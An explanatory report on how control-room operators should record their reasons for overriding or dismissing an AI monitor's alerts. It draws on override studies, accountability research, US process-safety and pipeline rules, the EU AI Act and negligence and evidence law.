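Suppose the reactor's AI monitor reports at 02:10 that the cooling flow has fallen by more than half. The operator reads the separate flow gauge, finds it normal and dismisses the alert. A useless entry would be "02:16, false alarm, night shift". A usable one might look like this:

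| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Times | Alert 02:10; decision 02:14; entry 02:16 |
| Person | Reactor operator, own login |
| System showed and recommended | Cooling flow 45% of normal, valve unmoved; read the separate gauge and start the standby pump if it is also low |
| Version and confidence | Monitor 3.2; about 9 in 100 alerts like this have been real |
| Decision | Alert dismissed, standby pump left off |
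| Reason | The flow meter is reading low; the cooling flow is normal |
| Evidence checked | Separate gauge at 98% of normal at 02:13; reactor temperature steady for 20 minutes |
| Compensating measures | Temporary alarm on the separate gauge at 90% of normal; 10 bar trip confirmed in service |
| Expiry | 08:00, or as soon as the temporary alarm sounds |
| Reviewer | Process engineer, 09:30 |
| Outcome | Technician found a blocked sensing line; the meter was reading 54% low and cooling had never failed |

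A technician can test the operator's reason by comparing the meter with the gauge. If the meter had been accurate, the engineer would have known that the operator had relied on a faulty gauge. An entry that says only "false alarm" could mean that the sensor had failed, that a real fault had cleared, that someone had stopped the pump on purpose, or that the operator was tired of the monitor. Each of these needs a different response, and by morning nobody may remember which one it was.

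### Grounds for refusing a warning

Managers make a similar decision, but with more time, when they choose which of a hazard study's recommendations to carry out. Guidance from the safety regulator OSHA, quoted in the CSB's Kuraray report, lets an employer decline a recommendation if the employer documents "in writing and based upon adequate evidence" that at least one of four grounds applies. The table adapts these grounds to an alert on the reactor.

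| OSHA's ground for declining | Equivalent for an alert | Evidence to record |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis contains material factual errors | The reading is wrong | A second instrument that disagrees |
| The recommendation is not necessary to protect the health and safety of employees or contractors | The condition is real but harmless in the plant's present state | The limit from the hazard study that still holds |
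| An alternative measure would protect people sufficiently | Something else is already dealing with it | The name of the measure, and a check that it is working |
| The recommendation is infeasible | The operator cannot do what the alert recommends, for example because the standby pump is in pieces | What the operator did instead |

Operators in a control room need to be more careful than people in a meeting about rejecting an action as infeasible. If an operator cannot start the standby pump, the reactor still has no cooling, so the operator should press the stop button or make a phone call, and never dismiss the alarm.

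Kuraray's policy listed much the same grounds but did not require managers to record which one applied. In March 2015, a relief system elsewhere in the plant blew ethylene sideways into the air, but it did not ignite. That year's hazard study team concluded that such a release could explode and kill workers, and recommended studying releases from the relief systems. Management did not accept the recommendation, and such a release caused the 2018 fire.

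The CSB could not establish why the managers refused. An employee who attended the review meetings recalled that there were more than 90 recommendations, that the review was postponed three or four times, and that small items took up time the important ones needed. The employee also thought that managers who had spent 20 or 30 years working only at Kuraray did not know the industry's standards. This is one person's impression, and it does not show which ground, if any, the managers had in mind.

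If the policy had required a written ground, the managers would have had few to choose from. They could hardly have claimed a factual error a few months after a real release, or a lack of danger when the team had described how workers might die. A study is seldom infeasible, so the remaining ground was alternative protection. The team had listed three safeguards for the reactor: operators opening the emergency valve when alarms sounded, the high-pressure interlock, and a pressure switch that closed the feeds. None of these controlled the pressure in 2018. If a manager had cited them in writing, a reviewer could have tested whether they were adequate.

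The CSB concludes that Kuraray would probably have prevented the accident if it had effectively evaluated such recommendations before declining them. Requiring only a written reason might have changed nothing, because someone can write "existing safeguards are adequate" without checking whether they are. OSHA's requirement for adequate evidence is therefore more valuable than its requirement for a written reason.

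### Fixed categories or free text

Hospitals have far more experience with override forms than industrial plants do. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and often asks for a reason when they override a warning. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) examined 4.2 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where doctors chose a reason from a menu and could then add a comment.

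| Reason entered | Share of overrides |
|---|---|
| "Physician approved override" | 43.4% |
| "No overridden reason selected" | 37.7% |
| "Physician reviewed drug interaction" | 7.8% |
| Other menu items | 10.9% |
| Free text | 0.3% |

About four in five entries contain no reason, since "physician approved override" only repeats what the doctor did. Roughly two-thirds of the free text was gibberish, such as "CCCC". Yet two pharmacists who compared 307 overrides with the patients' records judged 79.5% of them appropriate, so most of these doctors probably had a good reason but did not record it. For warnings about newly recorded allergies, only 43% of the sampled overrides were appropriate, and a safety officer reading the menu choices would have had little chance of finding the inappropriate ones.

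Override records can be uninformative even when the form offers a menu of sensible-looking reasons. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings in primary care, of which the study's reviewers judged 158 inappropriate. The most common reason, given in 44% of cases, was "will monitor as recommended". Doctors chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation in only 18 of those cases. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, also lists promises to monitor among the most common reasons. A promise to monitor can be checked only if the form asks what the person will monitor and until when.

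People rarely type comments, but the comments can contain reasons that the designers of a response menu did not anticipate. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined a blood-pressure warning for patients with kidney disease. The popular menu choices were plans, such as repeating the measurement. In 98 typed comments, doctors also wrote that another doctor was responsible, that the patient could not tolerate the drug, or that they disagreed with the advice.

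The reactor's form should therefore combine fixed choices with a line of free text. The operator picks one of the four adapted grounds, and the software prompts for the matching evidence, such as a gauge reading. A fifth choice, "cannot explain", starts an escalation. Without it, an operator who did not know the cause would have to pick a false ground. The free text can be optional for a minor alert and compulsory when the operator overrides the automation in the less safe direction.

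### Whether giving reasons changes decisions

Supporters of requiring written reasons often claim that it improves decisions, because people check more carefully when they expect to explain themselves. Psychologists have tested a version of this claim on people using automated systems.

Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students ran a simulated flight task, half of them with a monitoring aid that was right 94% of the time. When the aid failed to flag six events, students who had it missed 2.4 of them on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that the gauges contradicting it were always accurate. The aid still improved their overall score, from 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100.

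The same research group first tried accountability as a remedy in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* that people showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation.

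Other results are more favourable to accountability. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, except those who were held accountable. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, reports that accountable professional regulators recalled information more accurately and did not give undue weight to what they had read last.

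Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. For it to help, people must expect, before they decide, to answer to someone they respect whose views they do not know, and must feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Under other conditions accountability can do harm. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountable people stuck more firmly to failing projects or paid more attention to irrelevant details.

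Accountability also slows decisions. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, which covers 266 experiments, found many benefits, but the effect researchers observed most often was that people took longer to decide. The extra time is welcome in an office, but it is a problem when a reactor is ten minutes from tripping.

A trial of antibiotic prescribing comes closer to testing the effect of typing a reason into a form, which is different from expecting to face a questioner. According to EBSCO's *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections*, the trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* describes the prompt used in an earlier pilot, which contained a reminder of the guideline, a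 request for a justification and a warning that other clinicians would see the justification. If the doctor left the box blank, the patient's record would contain the line "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". Doctors who cancelled the prescription did not have to give a reason.

MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* gives the main trial's results.

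| Group | Inappropriate prescribing before | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% |
| E-mails comparing doctors with the best performers | 19.9% | 3.7% |

Prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in the justification group and 11 in the control group, so the justification itself accounts for about 7 points of the decline. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* gives a likely range of 2.9 to 9.1 points for this effect. The pilot had found no effect, but it was too small to rule out that justification more than halved or more than doubled the odds of a prescription.

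The trial does not show whether the effect came from the writing or the reminder. According to the trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the prompt was also meant to signal official disapproval of the prescription. The e-mails were nearly as effective, and they required no writing.

The hospital evidence on menus probably applies to control rooms too, because people handling many alerts will look for the fastest way through a form in any industry. The antibiotic result carries over less well. A guideline had already settled which choice was usually wrong, and the doctors faced that choice repeatedly. An operator rarely knows beforehand whether the AI is mistaken, and may see a particular fault once a year. Software can also hold a prescription until the doctor replies, but it cannot stop pressure from rising while it waits for an operator's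 reply.

### Before or after the act

Tetlock's conditions favour writing the reason before acting, but a reactor operator often doesn't have time. In the earlier time test, an attentive operator who started the standby pump avoided the trip by one minute, so filling in a two-minute form first would have caused the trip.

An operator who writes the record afterwards may use it to justify the decision. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's work, describes how people search for justifications when they must account for a decision that turned out badly. The company can limit this by having the software save the readings at the moment of the decision and timestamp the entry automatically. The operator could also record one spoken sentence while the pump starts and complete the form later.

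| Decision on the reactor | What the operator enters | When |
|---|---|---|
| Press the stop button, or open the cooling valve further | One line | Once the plant is steady, before the shift ends |
| Dismiss a minor alert | One menu choice and one reading | Straight after the check |
| Dismiss the 8 bar alarm, or any AI alert while the trip is bypassed | All the operator's fields | Straight after the check |
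| Keep the feed running against the automation, or restart after a trip | All the operator's fields, plus what the approver checked | Before acting |
| Respond to an alarm flood | One entry for the whole flood | Afterwards, with help from a colleague |

Short entries keep the workload manageable. The reactor's monitor produces about 96 alerts a year, so a one-minute entry for each takes just over an hour and a half a year. Only decisions need entries, because a form for every ordinary alarm would be impractical. Kuraray's control system averaged 395 alarms an hour in November 2016, and even a ten-second entry for each would have taken about 66 minutes of work every hour. A site with that many alarms has to reduce them first. Kuraray's team removed 64% of its configured alarms, but that did not prevent the alarm flood before the 2018 fire.

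### Who wrote it, and whether anyone changed it

An entry loses much of its value if someone can change it without a trace after an accident. Because OPC UA lets later comments replace earlier ones, the company should copy each entry to a store that accepts additions but no edits. Anyone correcting an entry then adds a new one that refers to the original.

Software can make tampering visible with a hash, a short code calculated from a text that changes if even one letter of the text does. It calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so altering an old entry makes every later hash wrong. Someone outside the control room should keep a daily copy of the latest hash, because otherwise a person with full access could alter an entry and recalculate all the hashes without being noticed. This method reveals later changes to an entry, but not whether the entry was true when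 it was written.

People and AI agents need separate identities in these records. If an AI agent lowers a control target through the operator's login, an investigator will conclude that the operator did it. Each agent should have its own account, and the log should show which actions the AI took alone, which it proposed and a person approved, and which a person chose. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a robust audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce.

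Operators should record their reasons as carefully as their actions. A language model can draft a fluent explanation in seconds, and a tired operator may accept it unread. Operators should therefore select their reason and enter the evidence before they see any draft, and the log should mark any wording that came from the AI. Otherwise, the log may contain a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect what the operator was thinking.

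### How the requirement can backfire

Tetlock and Mellers warn that judging people by their procedures can turn into an empty ritual, and the Saudi override menu fits that description. An override record is easier to check for a reactor than for a prescription, because much of the evidence is on file. If the separate gauge sends its readings to the plant's data system, software can check whether the gauge read 98% at 02:13. Operators will also take the form more seriously if someone replies to their entries. If no reviewer has used a field for a year, the company should probably delete it.

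Defensive wording is harder to prevent. *Do the Right Thing* found that managers who had to justify themselves sometimes emphasised information their audience would accept over the most accurate information. An operator who expects the production manager to read the entry has a reason to mention the production target. Rotating the reviewers and choosing some from outside production would make it harder for operators to predict who will read their entries, which is closer to Tetlock's unknown audience. Asking for readings also leaves less room for careful phrasing. Neither measure will help much if operators believe that the company will use their entries to discipline them.

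That fear is reasonable. The EDPS notes that organisations often blame the person at the controls when the causes lie in training, procedures or design. Even a careful operator will sometimes be wrong, because about one alert in 200 is real even when the separate gauge reads normal. Tetlock and Mellers describe judging people by their process, by their results, or by a combination of the two. For the reactor, a sensible combination would assess operators on what they checked and use the outcomes to correct the alarms and the AI.

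The most serious objection is that a form may discourage overrides that ought to happen. The antibiotic prompt worked by making one choice more troublesome than the other, and a form that appears only when operators reject the AI's advice does the same. The realistic crew in the earlier example caught 8 of 10 wrong recommendations and rejected 9 of 90 right ones. Suppose the form reduces both numbers to 6, and following bad advice does 12 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. The crew's total mistakes then fall from 11 to 10, but the total harm rises from 33 units to 54.

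Having to write a record can discourage overrides, and letting people stop the plant first and write later removes the worst of this effect. The company can also ask for a reason when operators accept advice, perhaps for one recommendation in 20 chosen at random, so that agreeing does not always avoid the form. This adds work and only partly offsets the incentive to agree. The EDPS also notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. A good record can protect such an operator, but only if managers accept that a reasonable override will sometimes be wrong.

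### Learning from reviewed records

Records improve a plant only if someone reads them. At the American hospital group Partners HealthCare, a student researcher looking through overridden alerts noticed by chance that some comments pointed to faults in the alerts themselves, according to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, then searched the comments systematically and found malfunctions in 26% of all active alert rules, which they call a lower bound. They suggest that organisations with little time start with comments containing words typical of annoyed users.

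Some of these faults are easy to understand once someone investigates. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital warning that appeared whenever doctors opened a medication check before the pharmacists had finished their part. Similarly, a plant alarm could easily sound at every start-up because the crew opens two valves in a different order than the engineers assumed.

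Good records also keep a company from making the wrong correction. Suppose the reactor's pressure alarm sounds 30 times in a hot summer, always at about 8.1 bar. If all 30 log entries read "false alarm", the engineers may raise the limit to 8.2 bar. That would shorten the response time by roughly a minute, the only minute the attentive operator had to spare. If the entries show that a second gauge also read 8.1 bar and that the cooling water was unusually warm, the alarms were true and the company should improve the cooling.

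An AI monitor that learns from these records will repeat their errors. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that a model is only as good as its training data. Of the monitor's 96 alerts a year, 8 are real. If operators dismiss two of the real ones and label them "false", 98% of the labels are still correct, but the model learns to treat a quarter of the year's real cooling system faults as normal. Slow faults such as scale are the most likely to be mislabeled, because a dismissal may look right for weeks.

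The label "false" also does not distinguish a healthy plant from a broken instrument. In the 02:10 entry, the monitor was wrong about the cooling but had detected a blocked sensing line. If engineers train it to treat such readings as normal, it may not raise an alarm when the flow really falls by half. They need at least three labels: process fault, instrument fault and no fault.

The model's developers should take labels from the outcome field after an inspection and leave out cases that nobody has checked. If technicians inspect only the alerts that operators believed, the training data will be biased because it will omit wrongly dismissed faults. Technicians therefore need to inspect some dismissed alerts too. The EDPS describes sampling as a practical way to review large numbers of automated decisions, but warns that errors outside the sample can go unnoticed. With two real faults among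 90 dismissals, a 10% sample has only about a 19% chance of finding at least one, and a 50% sample has a 75% chance. The reactor's monitor produces fewer than two alerts a week, so the company can inspect them all.

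## How the law and investigators use the records

After an accident, people who were never in the control room have to work out what happened there. Safety investigators want to prevent a repeat, while courts decide who was at fault and who pays. Both rely on logs that staff and software mostly produced for other purposes.

### Rebuilding a night on the reactor

Suppose the example reactor's relief valve opens at 03:30 and the escaping gas injures a contractor. An investigator collects the alarm log, the bypass log, the shift notes, the AI monitor's log and the plant data, which is the stored history of instrument readings and valve positions.

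| Source | Entry | Time in the record | Corrected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass log | 10 bar trip bypassed to replace its sensor; 4-hour limit; no closing entry | 21:30 | 21:30 |
| Shift notes | "Trip sensor changed, all OK" | 23:00 | 23:00 |
| Plant data | Cooling flow drops by more than half | 03:00 | 03:00 |
| AI log | Alert for low cooling flow | 03:14 | 03:05 |
| AI log | Operator dismisses the alert; reason left blank | 03:17 | 03:08 |
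| Alarm log | 8 bar alarm sounds | 03:15 | 03:15 |
| Alarm log | Operator acknowledges the alarm | 03:16 | 03:16 |
| Plant data | Pressure passes 10 bar; feed valve stays open | 03:25 | 03:25 |
| Plant data | Standby pump starts | 03:29 | 03:29 |
| Plant data | Relief valve opens | 03:30 | 03:30 |

The AI log also contains the drop in cooling flow, but at 03:09 instead of 03:00, which suggests that its clock was nine minutes fast. The corrected times show that the operator dismissed the alert seven minutes before the pressure alarm confirmed it. That is a much more ordinary mistake than dismissing it two minutes after the alarm, as the uncorrected times indicate.

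The readings could instead have reached the monitor nine minutes late, in which case its clock was right and the operator saw the alert only a minute before the alarm. Comparing the monitor's clock with a reliable one would show whether the clock was wrong or the readings were late, provided nobody has restarted the server and reset the clock.

After the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Ontario, the joint US–Canadian task force had serious trouble putting thousands of data items in order because clocks were not synchronised. It therefore recommended time-synchronised recorders in its 2004 report.

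The reactor's shift notes and bypass log are both accurate, although they seem to contradict each other. A technician replaced the sensor, but nobody took the trip out of bypass afterwards. The plant data confirm that the trip was still bypassed, because a working trip would have shut the feed valve at 03:25. The bypass had passed its time limit at 01:30, ninety minutes before the cooling failed.

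None of these records show why the operator dismissed the alert. The operator may have thought the flow meter had failed again, relied on the shift notes and assumed the trip would act, or cleared the message without reading it. The plant data can show that the separate flow gauge was also reading low at 03:08, but not whether anyone looked at it. The investigator has to ask the operator, who by then knows the outcome and may have a lawyer.

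Investigators can also lose evidence when systems overwrite old data. If a monitor keeps the readings behind each alert for only 72 hours, an investigator who arrives on the fourth day cannot see what was on the operator's screen. A brief dip may be missing from the plant data too, because many systems save a reading only when it has changed by a set amount.

After an accident, the company should copy every log on the first day, note how far each clock is off, and keep the version of the model that was running. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), guidance for employers from the law firm Morgan Lewis, warns that a system reset or data clean-up after an accident can later look like mishandling of evidence, even when staff meant well.

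### What US rules require

The process safety standard of the regulator OSHA, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers processes that contain listed hazardous chemicals above set quantities, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. These requirements bear most directly on overrides and alarms:

| Subject | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Safe limits | Document safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and evaluate the consequences of deviating from them |
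| Operating procedures | Write down the operating limits, the consequences of deviation and the steps to correct or avoid it; certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate |
| Emergency shutdown | Specify the conditions that require it and assign responsibility for it to qualified operators |
| Changes, other than like-for-like replacements | Before a change, address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any new procedures, the time it will last and who must authorise it |
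| Investigation | Start within 48 hours of an incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release; keep the report for five years |

The standard gives an investigator something to compare operators' actions with, though it does not require operators to write down why they dismissed an alarm. If the reactor's procedure tells the operator to press the stop button after five minutes without a diagnosis, the operator should have pressed it by about 03:20. Because of the 48-hour deadline, the monitor's 72-hour storage could leave as little as a day to copy the data.

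Pipelines have more specific rules. The federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, has similar control-room regulations for hazardous liquids (49 CFR 195.446) and gas (49 CFR 192.631). Both require a written alarm management plan.

| Duty | How often |
|---|---|
| Identify points affecting safety that staff have taken off scan, that have had alarms inhibited or given false alarms, or that have had forced or manual values for longer than the work required | At least once each calendar month |
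| Verify the set points and descriptions of safety-related alarms | When staff calibrate or change the instruments, and at least once each calendar year, no more than 15 months apart |
| Review whether the alarm management plan is effective | At least once each calendar year, no more than 15 months apart |
| Check that controllers' workload leaves them enough time to analyse and react to alarms | At least once each calendar year, no more than 15 months apart |

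A point that is "off scan" no longer sends fresh readings to the control room. An inhibited alarm is one that staff have stopped from sounding. A company can comply with the monthly check by checking on 1 July and again on 31 August, so an alarm could be silent for 61 days before anyone notices. Staff would find it within hours if they reviewed a list of inhibited alarms at every shift handover.

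The pipeline rules also require companies to have a method of recording shift changes and handovers. If a company departs from its control-room procedures, it must keep documentation showing that the departure was necessary for safe operation, which is close to requiring a written rationale. The shift lead at Marshall who allowed extra time beyond the ten-minute limit would have found it hard to write such a rationale, although the deadlines for companies to implement the rules came after that rupture.

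### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These duties are divided between providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it at work. A chemical company that buys an AI monitor is a deployer.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely.

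Deployers must follow the instructions for use. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces wording that also requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, and the Act adds that these people must have training, authority and support. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists further duties, including monitoring the system, reporting risks and incidents, and telling affected workers and their representatives that the company uses the system. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.

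Six months is a short time to keep logs that may be needed after an industrial accident. Many American states give an injured person two years or more to sue. The Act also has no general requirement for a person to explain an override or a dismissal. A company could keep every log for six months and still have no record of why the operator dismissed the 03:05 alert.

These duties are not in force yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from August 2026 because standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in the supply of gas or electricity, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as pressure equipment.

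Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor can keep selling new copies of an unchanged monitor. It could matter a great deal to plants whether retraining a monitor on their new data counts as a significant change.

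Every deployer must already take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, though the amended rule does not require deployers to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Which industrial AI the Act covers

An AI system used in a plant is usually high-risk only if it is a "safety component". The amended definition includes components intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. The legal text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes systems used only for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, optimisation or quality control, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

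Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls this a narrower test, but the practical change may be small. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) had interpreted the old definition in much the same way two months earlier.

An AI system can qualify as high-risk by two routes. Under the product route, the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The draft guidelines treat some self-assessment under mandatory standards as equivalent. The infrastructure route covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft guidelines also require the deployer to be a company that its government has designated as a "critical entity".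 Refineries, chemical plants and crude oil pipelines are not on the infrastructure list, so their AI would normally have to qualify under the product route.

| AI system | Probable position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts a runaway in a pressure vessel and shuts the reactor down | Covered from August 2028 | The draft guidelines give a very similar example; the vessel must also need outside assessment |
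| Alerts the operator to abnormal readings, like the reactor's monitor | Uncertain | Detecting abnormal behaviour can be a safety function, but the monitor must also be part of a regulated product |
| Adjusts a cooling valve to save energy | Depends on what a failure could do | Optimisation alone is outside, but a failure that endangers people brings it in |
| Stops a robot when a camera detects a person | Machinery rules | The amendments moved machinery to a separate regime |
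| Predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance | Probably outside | The pipeline's existing safety systems work independently |
| Finds documents or drafts shift notes | Probably outside | It only assists the user |

The law is least clear about advisory tools. *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples from the European Commission, classes anomaly detection for electricity grids as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not when it flags anomalies for an operator to check and so enriches the operator's decisions. A control-room engineer could reasonably describe the same software as doing either.

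Whether an AI system counts as a safety component may often depend on the plant's older protections. The draft guidelines require more than a theoretical possibility that a failure would endanger someone. If the AI that adjusts the reactor's cooling valve fails, the trip still acts, so the vendor can argue that the AI is not a safety component. The argument is weaker if the trip is bypassed for much of the year.

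The vendor's description of the system also matters, because the guidelines base its intended purpose on the instructions, technical documents and sales material. A vendor may describe a monitor as an efficiency tool while the plant treats its warnings as a safeguard in its hazard study. The plant should avoid this mismatch because, under Article 25, a company that changes an AI system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider.

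Only a few articles of the EU's AI Act still apply to AI in machines. By August 2028, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, this should spare manufacturers a separate assessment under each law. The amendments list the parts of the Act that the Commission must carry over, including logging, human oversight and incident reporting. The list omits Article 26, so a factory using an AI-controlled press may have no duty under the Act to keep its logs for six months.

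### What a dismissed alert can prove

In an American lawsuit over the contractor's injury, the log entry for 03:08 would help show that the company had received a warning. Federal law bars the use of the CSB's conclusions in suits for damages, but the alarm logs and plant data behind them remain available to both sides.

According to Morgan Lewis, if a monitoring tool repeatedly identifies the same danger and the company does nothing, an injured person's lawyers can use its records to argue that the company knew of the danger and accepted it. In states that allow punitive damages, they may describe this as conscious disregard for safety. Turning down a monitor's sensitivity because it was too noisy can look like wilful blindness unless someone recorded a sound reason at the time. The lack of an alert is no defence, because employers remain responsible for hazards that the software missed.

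A single dismissed alert is weak evidence that the operator knew about a problem when only 9% of such alerts are real. Dismissing the same alert twenty times in a month without an inspection would be much harder to explain.

For ordinary negligence, the question is whether the company took reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*, in which Judge Learned Hand considered a barge that had broken loose with nobody aboard. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution and

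cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

With the trip bypassed, a real fault on the reactor would cost about $500,000. At a 9% chance of a fault, the expected loss is $45,000, while reading the separate gauge costs a few dollars of the operator's time. Dismissing the alert without reading the gauge therefore fails the test by a wide margin.

On another night, the operator might read the gauge, find the flow normal and record this. The chance of a real fault would then be about 0.5% and the expected loss $2,500. A written reason that includes the reading lets the company show due care by arguing from the lower figure. This may not be enough, because the earlier calculation of call costs found that waking the engineer for $1,000 is still just worthwhile while the trip is out of service. If the operator reasonably believed the shift notes, however, they would have put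 the expected loss at only $110, and the fault lies more with the handover. Judges and juries rarely do this arithmetic, but they do ask what the person knew and how easy it would have been to check.

An untested explanation gives little legal protection. Before the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, a well test showed pressure that should not have been there. The crew attributed it to a "bladder effect" and carried on. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, partly because of how its staff had interpreted the test.

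That case concerned a pressure test. No well-known decision yet concerns a dismissed alert from industrial AI, and Morgan Lewis describes the likely arguments without citing one. In *Negligence & AI*, Och expects courts to apply existing negligence law to AI and to reach inconsistent results, since the United States has no single federal standard of care for it. Och also expects causation to be difficult to prove, because models change and several people may act between an output and an injury. A log that shows which version of the model was running and what a person did with its output could settle the question of causation early, in favor of either side.

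### When the records are gone

In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. A court first asks whether the company was in a lawsuit, or could expect one, and so should have preserved the data. It then asks whether the company failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether anyone can restore or replace the data.

If the company was at fault for losing data that cannot be replaced, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to repair any harm to the other side's case. It may presume that the data were unfavourable to the company, tell the jury to do so, or decide the case against the company only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the data.

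*Barry v. Big M Transportation*, a 2017 case in Alabama, involved a truck whose owner had lost the crash data from its engine computer. The judge found that the owner had not intended to deprive the other side of the data. He therefore refused to tell the jury to assume the data was unfavorable to the owner, but he let the jury hear that it had been lost. A plant could expect similar treatment if its monitor overwrote readings because nobody had thought to stop it. A manager who knew the readings would be overwritten after 72 hours and deliberately let that happen would face much greater legal risk.

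In the reactor example, the company could expect a lawsuit from the moment the contractor was hurt, so its duty to preserve the data would begin that night. Routine deletion before then is usually acceptable. The rule covers only electronic information, and courts apply other standards to physical evidence, so the company should also keep the flow meter and the old trip sensor.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, strengthens the presumptions against manufacturers. A court can presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or link is likely.

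### Whether keeping records creates liability

Company lawyers have good reason to worry about these records. Morgan Lewis points out that AI adds prompts, risk scores and dashboards to the material that the other side can demand in a lawsuit. The reactor's monitor will produce about 960 alerts in a decade, and an injured person's lawyer needs only one that was wrongly dismissed. An operator's frank entry, such as "meter broken again, nobody ever fixes it", could be the most damaging sentence in the case.

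A company's own rules can also be used against it. Och warns that courts may treat ambitious internal policies as the standard the company should have met, and advises companies to adopt policies they will carry out. If the reactor's procedure requires an engineer to review every dismissal by 09:30, but engineers do this only half the time, the company would have been better off requiring a weekly review and doing it.

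The monitor logs every warning automatically, even when operators don't record their reasons. If a company tells operators to write nothing, its records will therefore show that it was warned but not that anyone checked. American evidence rules add to the problem, because where a company regularly records a certain kind of event, the other side can use a missing entry to suggest that the event never happened. A company can normally rely on its own log only if someone with knowledge of the event made the entry at or near the time as part of a regular practice, so a statement that managers write after the accident is a poor substitute.

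A company can also be held responsible for failing to obtain warnings. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts had predicted. The tugs had no working radios, and the court held the owner liable even though few tug companies supplied them. After a gas explosion killed eight people in San Bruno, California, a jury in 2016 convicted the utility Pacific Gas and Electric of several pipeline safety offences, including failing to gather and use relevant data about threats to its pipelines.

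Companies that collect warnings and do not act on them have the most reason to worry about their records. The remedy is to act on the warnings or collect fewer of them. The law firm Morgan Lewis recommends separating everyday safety data from confidential legal analysis, which is reasonable after an accident. Sending records of ordinary alarm dismissals through lawyers to keep them secret would be a mistake, because the engineers who could repair a faulty flow meter might never see them.

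### The person closest to the accident

Good records can still lead to an unfair result if they describe only the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human, who had only limited control over what happened, absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

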